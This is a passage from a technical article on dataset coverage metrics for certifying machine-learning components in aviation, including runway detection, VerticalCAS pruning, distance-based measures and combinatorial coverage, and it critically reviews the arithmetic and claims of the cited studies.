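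Some of the gaps matter more than others. Balduzzi and colleagues expected the gap for long, narrow runways, because very few exist. They also dismiss the lack of data with a high sun, because the sun gets that high only briefly and in some parts of the world, and because its effect on the camera is practically the same at 70 degrees as at 90. They are right about where and when a high sun occurs. At Buochs in Switzerland, one of the airfields in the data, the sun never rises above about 66 degrees. In Florida it reaches about 86 degrees in June, but only about 66 at the end of March, when the project flew its demonstration there. If they are also right about the camera, the grid shouldn't have a separate interval above 70 degrees, since separate intervals are useful only if the difference between them affects the picture.

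The steep and offset approaches are harder to dismiss. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that they have few images of these approaches because flying them is dangerous. But the declared envelope includes glide slopes up to 8 degrees and lateral deviations up to 5 degrees, and it does not exclude the combination. Some recordings are possible, since the demonstration flights included approaches at the edges of both limits. The team also suggests transforming existing images and adding simulated ones, but the coverage analysis doesn't consider either method or the risk that such images differ from real ones.

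Another remedy is to narrow the envelope, for example by permitting steep approaches only near the centreline. This would do more than raise the ratio if the system refused to give guidance outside the new limits. The landing system is already designed to check the aircraft's approximate position against the declared limits, using satellite navigation and inertial sensors, so it could enforce a narrower envelope.

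Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the coverage ratio for the position parameters, with n from 1 to 10, on the combined training and validation data. At n = 1 the whole envelope is a single cell, so the ratio is 1. At n = 10, about 700 of the 1,000 cells contain data, a ratio of 0.7. The 1,000 cells imply three parameters, presumably lateral deviation, glide slope and distance. The ratio at n = 5 must be at least 0.7, because each cell at n = 5 consists of exactly eight cells of the n = 10 grid.

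If the grid spans the declared limits, each cell at n = 10 covers 1 degree of lateral deviation, 0.55 degrees of glide slope and about 315 m of distance. The dataset has over 200,000 images, an average of more than 200 per cell, but 300 cells are empty because most of the images have glide slopes between 3.5 and 4.5 degrees, less than a fifth of the declared range. Balduzzi and colleagues rightly count this clustering as a merit, since the data should resemble operations, but it does not raise the coverage ratio. The ratio also omits azimuth, pitch and roll, so a cell counts as filled even if every image in it shows a runway from an aircraft flying straight and level.

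Backgrounds cause a different problem because the formula assumes that each image belongs to exactly one category, but a single frame can show more than one background, such as plain and water. A developer can let such a frame fill two cells, although it shows neither background alone, or add a category for each mixture. With the toy envelope's four backgrounds, the second option increases the number of categories from 4 to 15 and the total number of cells from 288 to 1,080.

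### Designing a dataset from the envelope

A developer who can render images can fill an empty cell without waiting for a flight to reach it. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe how they started from an envelope and built a dataset called LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection). Most of its images come from Google Earth Studio, which renders views of the Earth from satellite and aerial pictures. The rest are frames from videos of real landings.

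They began with the geometry of a landing, which they call a generic landing approach cone. The table compares the cone's limits with those of the landing system that Balduzzi and colleagues built.

| Parameter | LARD | Landing system |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.08–3 nautical miles | 0.3–2 nautical miles |
| Vertical angle of the approach | 2.2° to 3.8° | 2.5° to 8° |
| Lateral angle | −4° to 4° | Up to 5° |
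| Yaw (azimuth) | −10° to 10° | Up to 30° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | Up to 20° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | Up to 30° |

If "up to" means in either direction, the landing system's envelope is over 100 times as large, measured as the product of the six ranges. Dividing each parameter into ten intervals would give each envelope a million cells, but the landing system's cells would be over 100 times as large, so equal coverage ratios would not mean equally fine coverage.

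Parameters with similar names can have different definitions. Cappi and colleagues measure the vertical angle from the aiming point, 300 m beyond the start of the runway, while Balduzzi and colleagues measure it from a point 150 ft (46 m) beyond the start. An aircraft 0.3 nautical miles before the start of the runway and at 3 degrees by the first definition is at 4.3 degrees by the second. A developer who merged the two datasets without converting the angles would put many images in the wrong cells.

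Cappi and colleagues then narrowed the envelope in two stages. To simplify the network's task, they first required that the runway be fully visible and have the standard stripes at its threshold, and that the aircraft be in the approach cone of only one runway. They later excluded clouds, precipitation and darkness because Google Earth Studio could not render bad weather or realistic nights. They have since added images from Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can render such conditions, and consider the second restriction obsolete.

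These restrictions make some cells within the table's ranges impossible. By the published definition, distance is measured to the aiming point, which is about 300 m past the start of the runway. An aircraft at the minimum distance of 0.08 nautical miles (148 m) has therefore already passed the start of the runway by about 150 m and can't have the whole runway in view. The same is true of any cell that lies entirely below 300 m, and a developer who left such a cell in the total could never reach 100% coverage.

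The next step was to translate the envelope into properties of images. Projecting the corners of a runway through the geometry of the camera shows where in the picture it can appear, and at what size and shape. Cappi and colleagues also sorted the contents of a scene by how much they should matter to the network:

- The runway's outline and main markings are essential to recognising it.
- The control tower, taxiways and tyre marks may help, but the network has to manage without them.
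- The colour of the surrounding land, and nearby buildings, mountains or water, should make no difference.

The last group is a useful source of grid parameters because a network is unlikely to learn to ignore surroundings that never vary in its training data.

A script selects random positions and orientations within the cone for each chosen runway. The rendering tool then draws the views, and another program calculates the pixel positions of the runway's corners, so nobody has to label them by hand. The developer still has to choose how many images to make of each runway. Cappi and colleagues warn that thousands of images of one runway may be so similar that the network overfits, while a few dozen may miss edge cases.

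They checked completeness by plotting the aircraft positions in three dimensions and the airports on a world map. The training positions span the whole cone, but the plot doesn't show yaw, pitch or roll, so it could look full even if every steeply banked image came from the same distance. Because the script records all six parameters for every rendered image, calculating a coverage ratio would have taken little extra work.

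Cappi and colleagues compared image properties between the training and test sets and found that the training set had too few images in which the runway fills a large part of the picture, as it does just before landing. They assumed that the test set represents the envelope faithfully, so the comparison would not reveal a gap common to both sets.

The frames from real videos are harder to place in any grid because their distance from the runway is unknown. Cappi and colleagues use the time remaining until landing instead. One minute before landing, an aircraft at 120 knots is 2 nautical miles away and one at 140 knots is 2.3. In a grid with ten distance intervals, that difference can put the image in the wrong cell.

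### Removing cells that need no data

Many cells in a full grid describe situations that can't arise. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a method for removing them before calculating the coverage ratio. The method comes from DLR and has five steps:

1. Group related parameters. For example, the type and intensity of precipitation can become a single parameter, provided that tests confirm that the merger hides no difference relevant to safety.
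2. Analyse how the remaining parameters depend on each other, and whether each dependency follows from physics or is only a statistical tendency.
3. Turn the dependencies into constraints that exclude impossible or harmless combinations.
4. Cut the parameters into intervals, with narrower ones where a small change matters more for safety.
5. Count the filled cells, list the empty ones, create scenarios for them and count again, until every remaining cell contains data.

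The second step distinguishes combinations that are physically impossible from those that are only statistically rare. A developer may remove the cells for impossible combinations, but Stefani and colleagues would remove those for rare ones only if the certification authority accepts this weaker standard.

The parameters of the landing system are a simple example of physical dependency. The requirements limit distance, glide slope and altitude, but the first two determine the third, apart from small effects such as the slope of the runway. Dividing each parameter into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells. Within any combination of a distance interval and a glide slope interval, the altitude varies by at most about 255 ft. Each altitude interval spans 220 ft, so each combination can include at most three altitude intervals, and at least 700 of the 1,000 cells are impossible.

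Stefani and colleagues tried the method on VerticalCAS, an experimental collision-avoidance system. It is a controller rather than a perception model. Its neural network takes a few numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, and outputs advice to the pilot to climb, descend or do neither. Because these inputs are the operating parameters themselves, factors such as background or haze don't complicate the grid.

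| Input | Range | Intervals at first | Intervals after fixing two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude relative to the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 possible values | 9 | 1 |
| **Cells** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

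Fixing two of the inputs removed 99.7% of the cells. Stefani and colleagues fixed the previous advice because it serves to keep the advice from oscillating and doesn't describe the encounter's geometry. They fixed the intruder's vertical rate because the intruder flew level in all their scenarios. Neither reason shows that the removed cells are impossible. The full network still receives both inputs and could respond badly to a climbing intruder, a case the smaller grid can't represent.

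They then applied two constraints. The first excludes intruders too far above or below to become a threat in the time available. Its derivation takes three steps:

- A near mid-air collision requires the two aircraft to be within 100 ft vertically at their closest approach.
- The aircraft's maximum vertical rate is 3,200 ft/min, or 53.3 ft per second. With the intruder in level flight, the vertical gap can shrink by at most 53.3 × τ ft in the τ seconds that remain.
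- For the gap to end at 100 ft or less, it can be no more than 100 + 53.3τ ft now.

The envelope itself stops at 1,500 ft, so the largest relevant altitude difference is

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 ft. It reaches 1,500 ft at about 26 seconds, and beyond that the constraint removes no cells. If the intruder could also climb or descend at the same rate, the gap could close twice as fast. The limit at 10 seconds would then be 1,167 ft, and the constraint would stop removing cells at about 13 seconds.

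The second constraint excludes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, as when the lower one is descending. Together, the two constraints reduce the 192,000 cells to 76,416. The altitude limit keeps 79.6% of the area of the altitude–time rectangle, and the second constraint halves what remains, which gives an estimate of about 76,400 cells. The altitude limit therefore shrinks the grid by a factor of only 1.26 and the second constraint by a factor of 2, while fixing two inputs shrank it by a factor of 288.

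Stefani and colleagues say that the constraints discard no combination relevant to safety. This is true of the altitude limit as long as the intruder flies level, but the rule about diverging aircraft discards some relevant encounters. For example, an aircraft that is 50 ft below the intruder and descending at 300 ft/min, with 5 seconds until the closest approach, will descend another 25 ft and pass 75 ft below the intruder. That is a near mid-air collision by their own 100 ft threshold. A safer rule would remove diverging encounters only if the vertical gap will exceed 100 ft by the closest approach.

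The data came from earlier simulations and contained 1.97 million rows of recorded values, but they filled only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. After the constraints reduced the number of cells to 76,416, the data filled 2,001 of them, or 2.62%.

Coverage fell because a larger share of the removed cells was filled (3.9%) than of the remaining cells. The removed cells included over two-thirds of all the filled cells, probably because the simulated aircraft took avoiding action about 30 seconds before the closest approach, so many rows record aircraft that were already moving apart. Removing cells can therefore lower a coverage ratio as well as raise it. Here the lower figure is more informative because it excludes data about mostly harmless encounters.

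The same research group found much higher coverage for single parameters. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) used simulation data from the same earlier experiments and divided each parameter's range into 100 intervals. The data covered about 90% of the intervals for relative altitude, 64% for own vertical rate and all of them for time to closest approach. The ranges and interval widths differ from those in the other study, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but these differences are unlikely to explain a drop from 64% or more to about 3%. Coverage drops mainly because simulated flights follow similar paths, so the data contain most values of each parameter but few of the possible combinations.

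Perception models will benefit less from physical constraints than VerticalCAS did. Geometry links distance, angle and altitude, but no equation links the color of an aircraft to the brightness of a cloud. Stefani and colleagues also restrict their method to parameters that are continuous or have a natural order. Time of day qualifies because a developer can convert it to a level of light. They leave parameters without an order, such as background, for separate treatment.

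### Measures that need no cells

The boundaries between cells are partly arbitrary. Two almost identical images can fall into different cells if a boundary runs between them, and two quite different images can fall into the same cell. In *Coverage-driven synthetic data generation for machine learning assurance* (2024), Hirschle, Kirov and colleagues therefore examined measures that use the distances between data points directly. Both DLR coverage studies discuss the results.

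A convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that encloses all the data points. Its coverage is the hull's volume divided by the volume of the ODD. Another measure is the fraction of the ODD occupied by balls of fixed radius centered on the data points. For a single parameter, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest, and each ball is a short interval.

Suppose the declared sun elevation runs from 5 to 90 degrees, and a dataset has 100 images with the sun at 20 degrees and 100 with it at 60.

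| Measure | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Coverage ratio with ten equal intervals | 20% |
| Convex hull | 47% |
| Balls of radius 5°, lengths added together | 2,353% |
| Balls of radius 5°, overlaps counted once | 24% |
| Balls of radius 20°, overlaps counted once | 88% |

The hull includes everything between 20 and 60 degrees, where there are no images. Adding 1,000 images in that gap would leave the hull's coverage at 47%, because a hull changes only when a point falls outside it. One image at each of the 64 corners of the landing system's six-parameter envelope would produce a hull with 100% coverage. Stefani and colleagues add that the method scales poorly to many parameters.

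A hull can also enclose conditions outside the ODD, as Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. In VerticalCAS, for example, the rule about diverging aircraft leaves only the encounters in two opposite quarters of the rectangle of relative altitude and own vertical rate. A hull around both quarters would include half of the encounters that the rule removed.

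The ball measure depends heavily on the chosen radius, and more so as the number of parameters grows. If each of six parameters runs from 0 to 1, the combined volume of 200,000 balls is 103% of the envelope for a radius of 0.1, but only 1.6% for a radius of 0.05. The measure can exceed 100%, as it also does in the table, when the calculation adds up balls that overlap or extend beyond the envelope. Both percentages would be the same even if all 200,000 images were identical.

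Hirschle and colleagues proposed kernel density estimation as a more scalable alternative. It replaces each data point with a smooth bump and adds the bumps together, so the total is high where data are plentiful and low where they are scarce. A developer can then look for the lowest values within the ODD and collect data there. Unlike a hull, the estimate changes when images are added in a gap.

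The width of the bumps matters as much as the radius of the balls. In the sun example, bumps with a standard deviation of 5 degrees make the density at 40 degrees less than 0.1% of the density at 20 degrees, so the gap is obvious. With a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the density is highest at 40 degrees, about 7% higher than at 20 degrees, even though the nearest image is 20 degrees away. A developer should therefore try several widths before concluding that there is no gap. A low density may also be correct if the condition is rare in operation.

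Christensen and colleagues use similar bumps for a different purpose, to construct an ODD from data that someone has already collected. Each bump αᵢ has a height of 1 at its data point and declines towards 0. They combine the bumps as

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

and include a condition x in the ODD if α(x) exceeds a threshold. A condition halfway up two bumps scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The score can never exceed 1, however many bumps overlap. Ten copies of one record could still raise a score of 0.5 to 0.999, so the method first merges records that are closer together than a documented resolution. It can also use examples known to lie outside the ODD, by shrinking the bumps that reach them.

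An ODD built this way can follow dents and holes that a hull would fill in. But using it to test the coverage of the data that produced it would be circular, because any condition missing from the data would also be missing from the ODD. Comparing the ODD with an envelope that experts declared independently is more useful, because any region in the envelope but not in the ODD is a likely gap in the data.

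*Defining coverage of an operational domain using a modified nearest-neighbor metric* proposes another alternative, a measure for validating simulation models with a limited number of experiments. The measure penalises extrapolation, meaning prediction beyond the tested conditions, and therefore favours experiments near the boundaries of the domain. For an aviation dataset, it would favour images at the declared limits, which ordinary recordings seldom contain.

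All of these measures need a distance between any two conditions. Rescaling can make a degree of roll comparable with a metre of distance, although the choice of scale affects the result. There is no obvious distance between a rotorcraft and a drone, or between water and cloud. A developer can apply the measures separately within each combination of categories, but the toy envelope has 72 such combinations and only one continuous parameter, so most of the grid would remain.

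## Counting combinations of two or three conditions

Combinatorial coverage avoids the full grid by considering only a few parameters at a time. It handles categories such as background as easily as numbers. A 2-way combination, or pair, fixes the values of two parameters and leaves the others free, as in "rotorcraft, against water", and a triple fixes three. The million-cell grid for the landing system's position and orientation has only 1,500 pairs and 20,000 triples. Each image fills one cell but shows 15 pairs and 20 triples.

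A count of pairs can't reveal a gap that involves three conditions. How much this matters depends on how many conditions have to coincide before a system fails, and software testers have data on this.

### How many conditions trigger a software failure

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) compared failure reports from several kinds of software and counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the failure needs two conditions. In 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs of conditions would have found 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In bug reports for a web browser and a web server, over 70% of failures needed one or two conditions, and none needed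 more than six.

Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) break down the web server's failures further. A single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40%, two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. In tests of the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, covering all pairs found over 80% of the correctness and convergence flaws in the planner, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

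A device with 20 inputs of ten values each has 10²⁰ possible settings, but far fewer tests can cover every combination of values for any four inputs. There are 48,450,000 such combinations, and each test covers 4,845 of them, so 10,000 tests would be enough if none repeated a combination. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would be enough in practice. A table of tests that includes every t-way combination (here, t = 4) is called a covering array.

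The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the resulting principle the interaction rule. If no failure involves more than t factors, testing all t-way combinations is in some sense equivalent to testing everything. Whether this condition holds is an empirical question, and Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* describes the evidence for it as "certainly not conclusive". One of the studies it lists, on a module of the airliner collision-avoidance system TCAS, used errors that researchers had planted.

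### Whether the evidence applies to neural networks

These failure reports come from conventional software, as does the usual explanation for the pattern. A programmer who writes "if altitude = 0 and volume < 2.2" can create a fault that needs exactly two conditions to trigger it. SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, presented a comparison of the fault data with 7,685 branch conditions from "if" and "while" statements in avionics software. The number of variables per branch condition was distributed much like the number of factors per fault. Kacker and Kuhn, in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, closely reproduced the fault data with a model that starts from the distribution of such branch conditions.

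Nobody writes conditions like these into a neural network, and its failures may well come from effects that build up gradually. Suppose that distance, haze and a sun ahead of the camera each halve the contrast of an aircraft, and that the detector needs a quarter of the original contrast. The detector then works under any two of these conditions but fails when all three coincide. Dirt on the lens or a pale aircraft could add a fourth or fifth condition.

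Kuhn, in *Assured Autonomy*, gives two examples from accidents with automated cars. In one, a combination of two factors, a white truck and a bright sky, kept a camera from recognising the truck. The other involved at least three factors, including rain and the direction of the sun. They show that combinations matter, but two accidents are too few to show how often two factors are enough to cause a failure.

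Testing a program and training a network also differ in how often a combination needs to appear. A deterministic program that fails on a combination will fail the first time a test includes it. A network learns from repeated examples, so one occurrence in the training data may not be enough to influence it, as Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*.

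Full pair coverage therefore gives less assurance for images than it might for software, but it is still an easy way to find gaps that single-parameter checks miss. In the tank photographs described earlier, coverage is 100% for single values but only 50% for pairs.

### Two formulas

Combinatorial coverage compares a dataset with everything that is possible. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as

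CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in dataset D, Uₜ is the set of valid ones, and the bars mean "number of".

A developer may instead want to compare two datasets, such as training images and images from service. For this purpose Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced set difference combinatorial coverage:

SDCCₜ(T \ S) = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

The numerator counts the combinations that appear in T but not in S. If S is the training set and T is the service data, a value of 0 means that the training set includes every combination in the service data, and 1 means that it includes none of them. Lower values are therefore better, even though the metric has "coverage" in its name.

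Swapping the datasets changes the set difference. Suppose the training set for the toy envelope has every pair except rotorcraft against water. An offshore operator encounters only rotorcraft, against sky or water, at all distances, sun positions and visibilities. Its data contain 55 pairs, one of which is missing from the training set, so the set difference is 1/55, or 1.8%. In the other direction, 46 of the 100 training pairs never occur offshore, so the set difference is 46%. If half of the operator's encounters are against water, half of its images contain the missing pair, even though the set difference is only 1.8%.

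### The toy envelope without rotorcraft over water

The toy envelope's five parameters have 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 values. Multiplying these numbers two at a time and adding the ten products gives 101 pairs. Doing the same three at a time gives 314 triples. The table compares the three coverage figures for datasets with different gaps.

| Dataset | Pairs | Triples | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rotorcraft against water | 100/101 (99%) | 305/314 (97%) | 264/288 (92%) |
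| No rotorcraft against water in haze | 101/101 (100%) | 313/314 (99.7%) | 276/288 (96%) |
| No haze with the sun ahead, and no drones beyond 1 km | 98/101 (97%) | 285/314 (91%) | 200/288 (69%) |
| 16 well-chosen images | 101/101 (100%) | At most 160/314 (51%) | 16/288 (6%) |

In the first row, removing one pair also removes nine triples (one for each of the four distances, three sun positions and two visibilities) and 24 cells. A developer who reads only "99% of pairs" could easily accept the dataset, although it contains no helicopters over the sea. The 92% cell coverage is more alarming, but a list of 24 empty cells doesn't make their single cause obvious. The list of missing pairs has one entry, which describes the flight to record. Printing the missing combinations next to the percentage is therefore useful.

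The second row has a gap that doesn't show up in the pair count, because other images cover all three pairs: rotorcraft against water, rotorcraft in haze, and water in haze.

The last row is the most extreme. Distance and background alone have 16 pairs, and each image shows only one, so pair coverage needs at least 16 images. Sixteen are enough if the developer spreads the values of the other three parameters evenly across them. Full triple coverage needs at least 48 images, and 48 are enough with a suitable arrangement. Full pair coverage is only a minimum requirement, because a dataset of 16 images can meet it and nobody would train or approve a detector on so few.

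The number of images needed to cover every pair of values grows slowly as parameters are added. The landing system's full list of 16 parameters, with two values each, gives 480 pairs, and eight images can include them all.

### Impossible combinations, bins and weights

As with cells, the total should include only valid combinations. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example in which constraints reduce 36 possible test cases to 34. In the toy envelope, excluding drones at 2–4 km removes one pair, nine triples and 24 cells. Excluding them only in haze removes one triple and 12 cells but no pairs, because drones at that distance remain valid in clear air.

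Set difference coverage needs no list of valid combinations because its denominator contains only recorded combinations, which are possible, barring labelling errors. However, it does not detect combinations missing from both datasets.

Both metrics require the developer to divide continuous quantities into intervals, or bins, and the choice of bins affects the result. If the developer splits each distance interval of the toy envelope in two, the number of pairs rises from 101 to 149. The dataset that lacks rotorcraft against water then scores 148/149, or 99.3%, instead of 99.0%, although its gap is just as large.

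*M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, points out that the choice of parameters also determines what a coverage guarantee means. In the toy envelope, a developer could merge background and visibility into one parameter with eight values, such as "water in haze". The envelope would then have 113 pairs, and full coverage would need at least 32 images. The missing rotorcraft against hazy water would now show up as a missing pair.

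Plain coverage also treats every combination as equally important. Cheng and colleagues (2018) proposed a weighted variant for automated driving, called quantitative projection coverage. Experts assign each combination a weight, which is the minimum number of data points it needs for full coverage. Suppose that each of the 12 pairs involving water needs ten images and each of the other 89 needs one. If a score credits images only up to the required number, a dataset that lacks only images of rotorcraft against water scores 199/209, or 95%. The weights make the gap more visible, but someone has to justify requiring ten images for each water pair.

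In a pilot study with classical machine-learning methods, Lanus, Lee and colleagues varied how unevenly combinations occurred in the training data. As the imbalance grew, performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose. Standard measures of a feature's importance did not predict the effect, and adding data did not always remove it.

### Transfer between two regions in satellite images

The best-known application of set difference coverage to aircraft uses satellite images. Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, trained a network to decide whether an image contained an aircraft. They had 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A network trained on the Southern images reached 93% accuracy in the North, 5 percentage points below the target. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*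 (2024), an abstract by researchers at NIST and Virginia Tech, reports that a network trained on the smaller Northern set lost no accuracy in the South.

To explain this, the researchers described each image by 12 colour statistics: the mean and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. They divided each statistic into three equal ranges and paired each range with each possible correct answer, "plane" or "no plane", which gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 pairs.

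| | Southern images | Northern images |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs present | 60/72 (83%) | 67/72 (93%) |
| Pairs absent from the other region | 1/60 (2%) | 8/67 (12%) |

The training data from the South therefore lacked more of the pairs found in the North than the Northern data lacked of those found in the South, which is consistent with the loss of accuracy. All of the missing pairs involved images with a plane.

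However, this single comparison is weak evidence for the metric, because a metric with no predictive value would get the direction right half the time. The bins are also crude. Mean saturation ranges from 0.035 to 0.154 across the six images with listed values, and all six fall in the lowest bin.

The missing combinations also can't account for most of the errors. Of the five-value combinations in the North, 18% were absent from the South, but only about 150 Northern images contained any of them. The network was 93% accurate, so it misclassified about 760 images. Even if it got all 150 wrong, they would be about a fifth of its errors.

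Cody, Adams and colleagues next moved these images into the training set and tested on the remaining Northern images. They compared the result with what they got from moving the same number of randomly chosen images.

| Images moved | Accuracy, chosen by missing combinations | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 146 (combinations that include the answer) | 96% | 95% |
| 157 (all combinations) | 97% | 95% |

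The gain is less certain than it looks, because each method leaves different images for testing. If the chosen images were the hardest ones, removing them from the test set would by itself raise accuracy by up to 1.4 points, enough to explain all of the advantage of the 146 images and much of the advantage of the 157. A fair comparison would set aside a common test set before choosing any images.

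### Removing combinations on purpose

A more direct way to find out whether a missing combination matters is to remove it from the training data and retrain. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes such an experiment on RarePlanes, another collection of satellite images with labelled aircraft. The researchers first built a test set that included every combination. For each combination, they then trained a new network on data without it, keeping the dataset size and training settings constant, and compared the network's results on test images with and without that combination.

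Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) reported the statistical results in a talk with the same title as the 2022 paper by Cody, Lanus and colleagues. The table gives p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of aircraft that the network finds.

| Factor | Precision | Recall |
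|---|---|---|
| Biome (type of landscape) | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Season | 0.149 | 0.038 |
| Satellite's maximum angle from vertical | 0.641 | 0.239 |

Lanus and Freeman count the first three factors as affecting both measures and season as affecting recall only. With ten tests, one p-value below 0.05 is likely to occur by chance fairly often, so a cautious threshold would be 0.005. Biome and hour of day still meet it. They correspond roughly to background and sun position in the toy envelope. This supports including those two parameters in a traffic detector's ODD, although both look very different in images from an aircraft camera.

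The experiment can also show which parameters to leave out of the count. If the viewing angle has no effect, including it adds pairs that make no difference to the network and dilutes the ones that do. But the test needs a new network for every excluded combination, so it takes a lot of compute for a large detector, and it examines only factors that somebody has recorded. The same group has since built a tool, CODEX, that calculates both coverage metrics and helps run these experiments.

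### Whether missing combinations predict errors

Cody, Lanus and colleagues studied the link between set difference coverage and error on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. Each image had four factors:

- the digit itself;
- whether the digit contains a closed loop;
- the average pixel value, in four bins;
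- one of 25 regions in a map of the images that an autoencoder had learned.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs missing from the rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the third column rises. That column measures how much of the training data is absent from the test, but a developer would worry about conditions in service that are absent from training. The last column measures those, and it hardly follows accuracy. It is 7% at both 15 and 75 degrees, although the network is right 95% of the time at 15 degrees and 20% of the time at 75.

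The correlation also depended on including the autoencoder's regions as a factor. It disappeared without them, because turning a digit doesn't change its loop and doesn't change its average pixel value much. Coverage of the other three factors would have been nearly perfect even for images that the network couldn't recognize.

Sorting individual images worked better. The researchers divided each rotated set into images whose pairs all occurred in training and images with at least one new pair. At 45 degrees, accuracy was 49% on the first group and 18% on the second. At 15 degrees, it was 96% and 81%. Images with a new pair were harder, so a developer could collect them into a demanding test set. But images without a new pair could also be hard. At 90 degrees, 6,848 of the 10,000 images contained no new pair, and the network classified only 21% of them correctly.

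They also compared two training sets for recognising digits turned by 30, 45 and 60 degrees, one with digits at 15 degrees and the other with digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. With the broader set, 232 of the 30,000 test images contained a pair of conditions absent from training, compared with 1,337 for the narrower set. Accuracy on the remaining images was 85% with the broader set and 75% with the narrower one. But the broader set also had 12,000 images instead of 9,000 and included one of the test angles, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coverage from these advantages.

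### The criticism by Li and colleagues

The digit experiment was partly a reply to a 2019 paper by Li and colleagues, *Structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading*. Their target was coverage inside the network, where the factors are the activations of individual neurons. DeepCT, for example, keeps a table of neuron combinations and generates inputs to produce the missing ones, as *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes. Li and colleagues made two objections, which Cody, Lanus and colleagues quote:

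- Most of the possible combinations belong to adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered to mislead the network. Natural images occupy a very small part of the space, so a high score says little about them.
- In initial experiments with natural inputs, the coverage of a test set did not correlate with the number of inputs that the network misclassified.

Set difference coverage avoids the first objection because it compares only two sets of natural images. Cody, Lanus and colleagues also consider the second objection refuted, because accuracy and set difference were correlated in their table, but this goes too far. They measured a different quantity, on factors of the images instead of neurons, and found the correlation in one direction only and with one essential factor. Their results show that some coverage metrics can track error, but they don't overturn the finding about neurons.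 *M$^3$-Test* cites later work in which increasing neuron coverage also did not correspond to finding more defects, so its own experiments judge a set of tests by the failures it exposes.

The first objection is much weaker for declared operating conditions such as distance and background, because most pairs in the toy envelope describe ordinary flights and a developer can remove the impossible ones.

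### Learning better factors

Since the result depends so much on the factors, it might be better to have an algorithm choose them than a person. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, tried metric learning, which transforms the data so that examples of different classes lie further apart. They used six small tabular datasets, none containing images, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They divided each transformed feature into five bins and trained three kinds of classifier. They then calculated what share of the training combinations was missing from the correctly classified test examples, and what share from the misclassified ones. They took a wider gap between the two shares to mean that the metric anticipated error better.

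Six datasets, each tested with combinations of two, three and four values, gave 18 cases. The best of three metric-learning methods widened the gap in 10 cases, made no significant difference in 5 and narrowed it in 3. All three failures came from the rice data.

Two features of the design weaken this result. First, a small group of examples contains fewer combinations than a large one. For rice, a classifier with 92% accuracy gets about 700 test examples right and 60 wrong, so the 60 would lack more of the training combinations even if the errors were random. The gap should then grow with accuracy, as Cody and Freeman found. Comparing the misclassified examples with equally small random samples of correct ones would remove this effect. Second, the transformation used all the available data, including the correct answers for the test examples, which a developer won't have for future flights.

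### Choosing which images to label

Coverage may be more useful for deciding what to label next. A developer with thousands of hours of video can't label all of it, so active learning methods select the most useful examples. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) score each unlabelled example by the combinations it would add to the labelled set, giving each missing t-way combination a weight of 1/t.

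Suppose the toy dataset lacks only rotorcraft against water. An image of that pair would add one pair, three triples, three combinations of four values and one full cell:

1 × ½ + 3 × ⅓ + 3 × ¼ + 1 × ⅕ = 2.45

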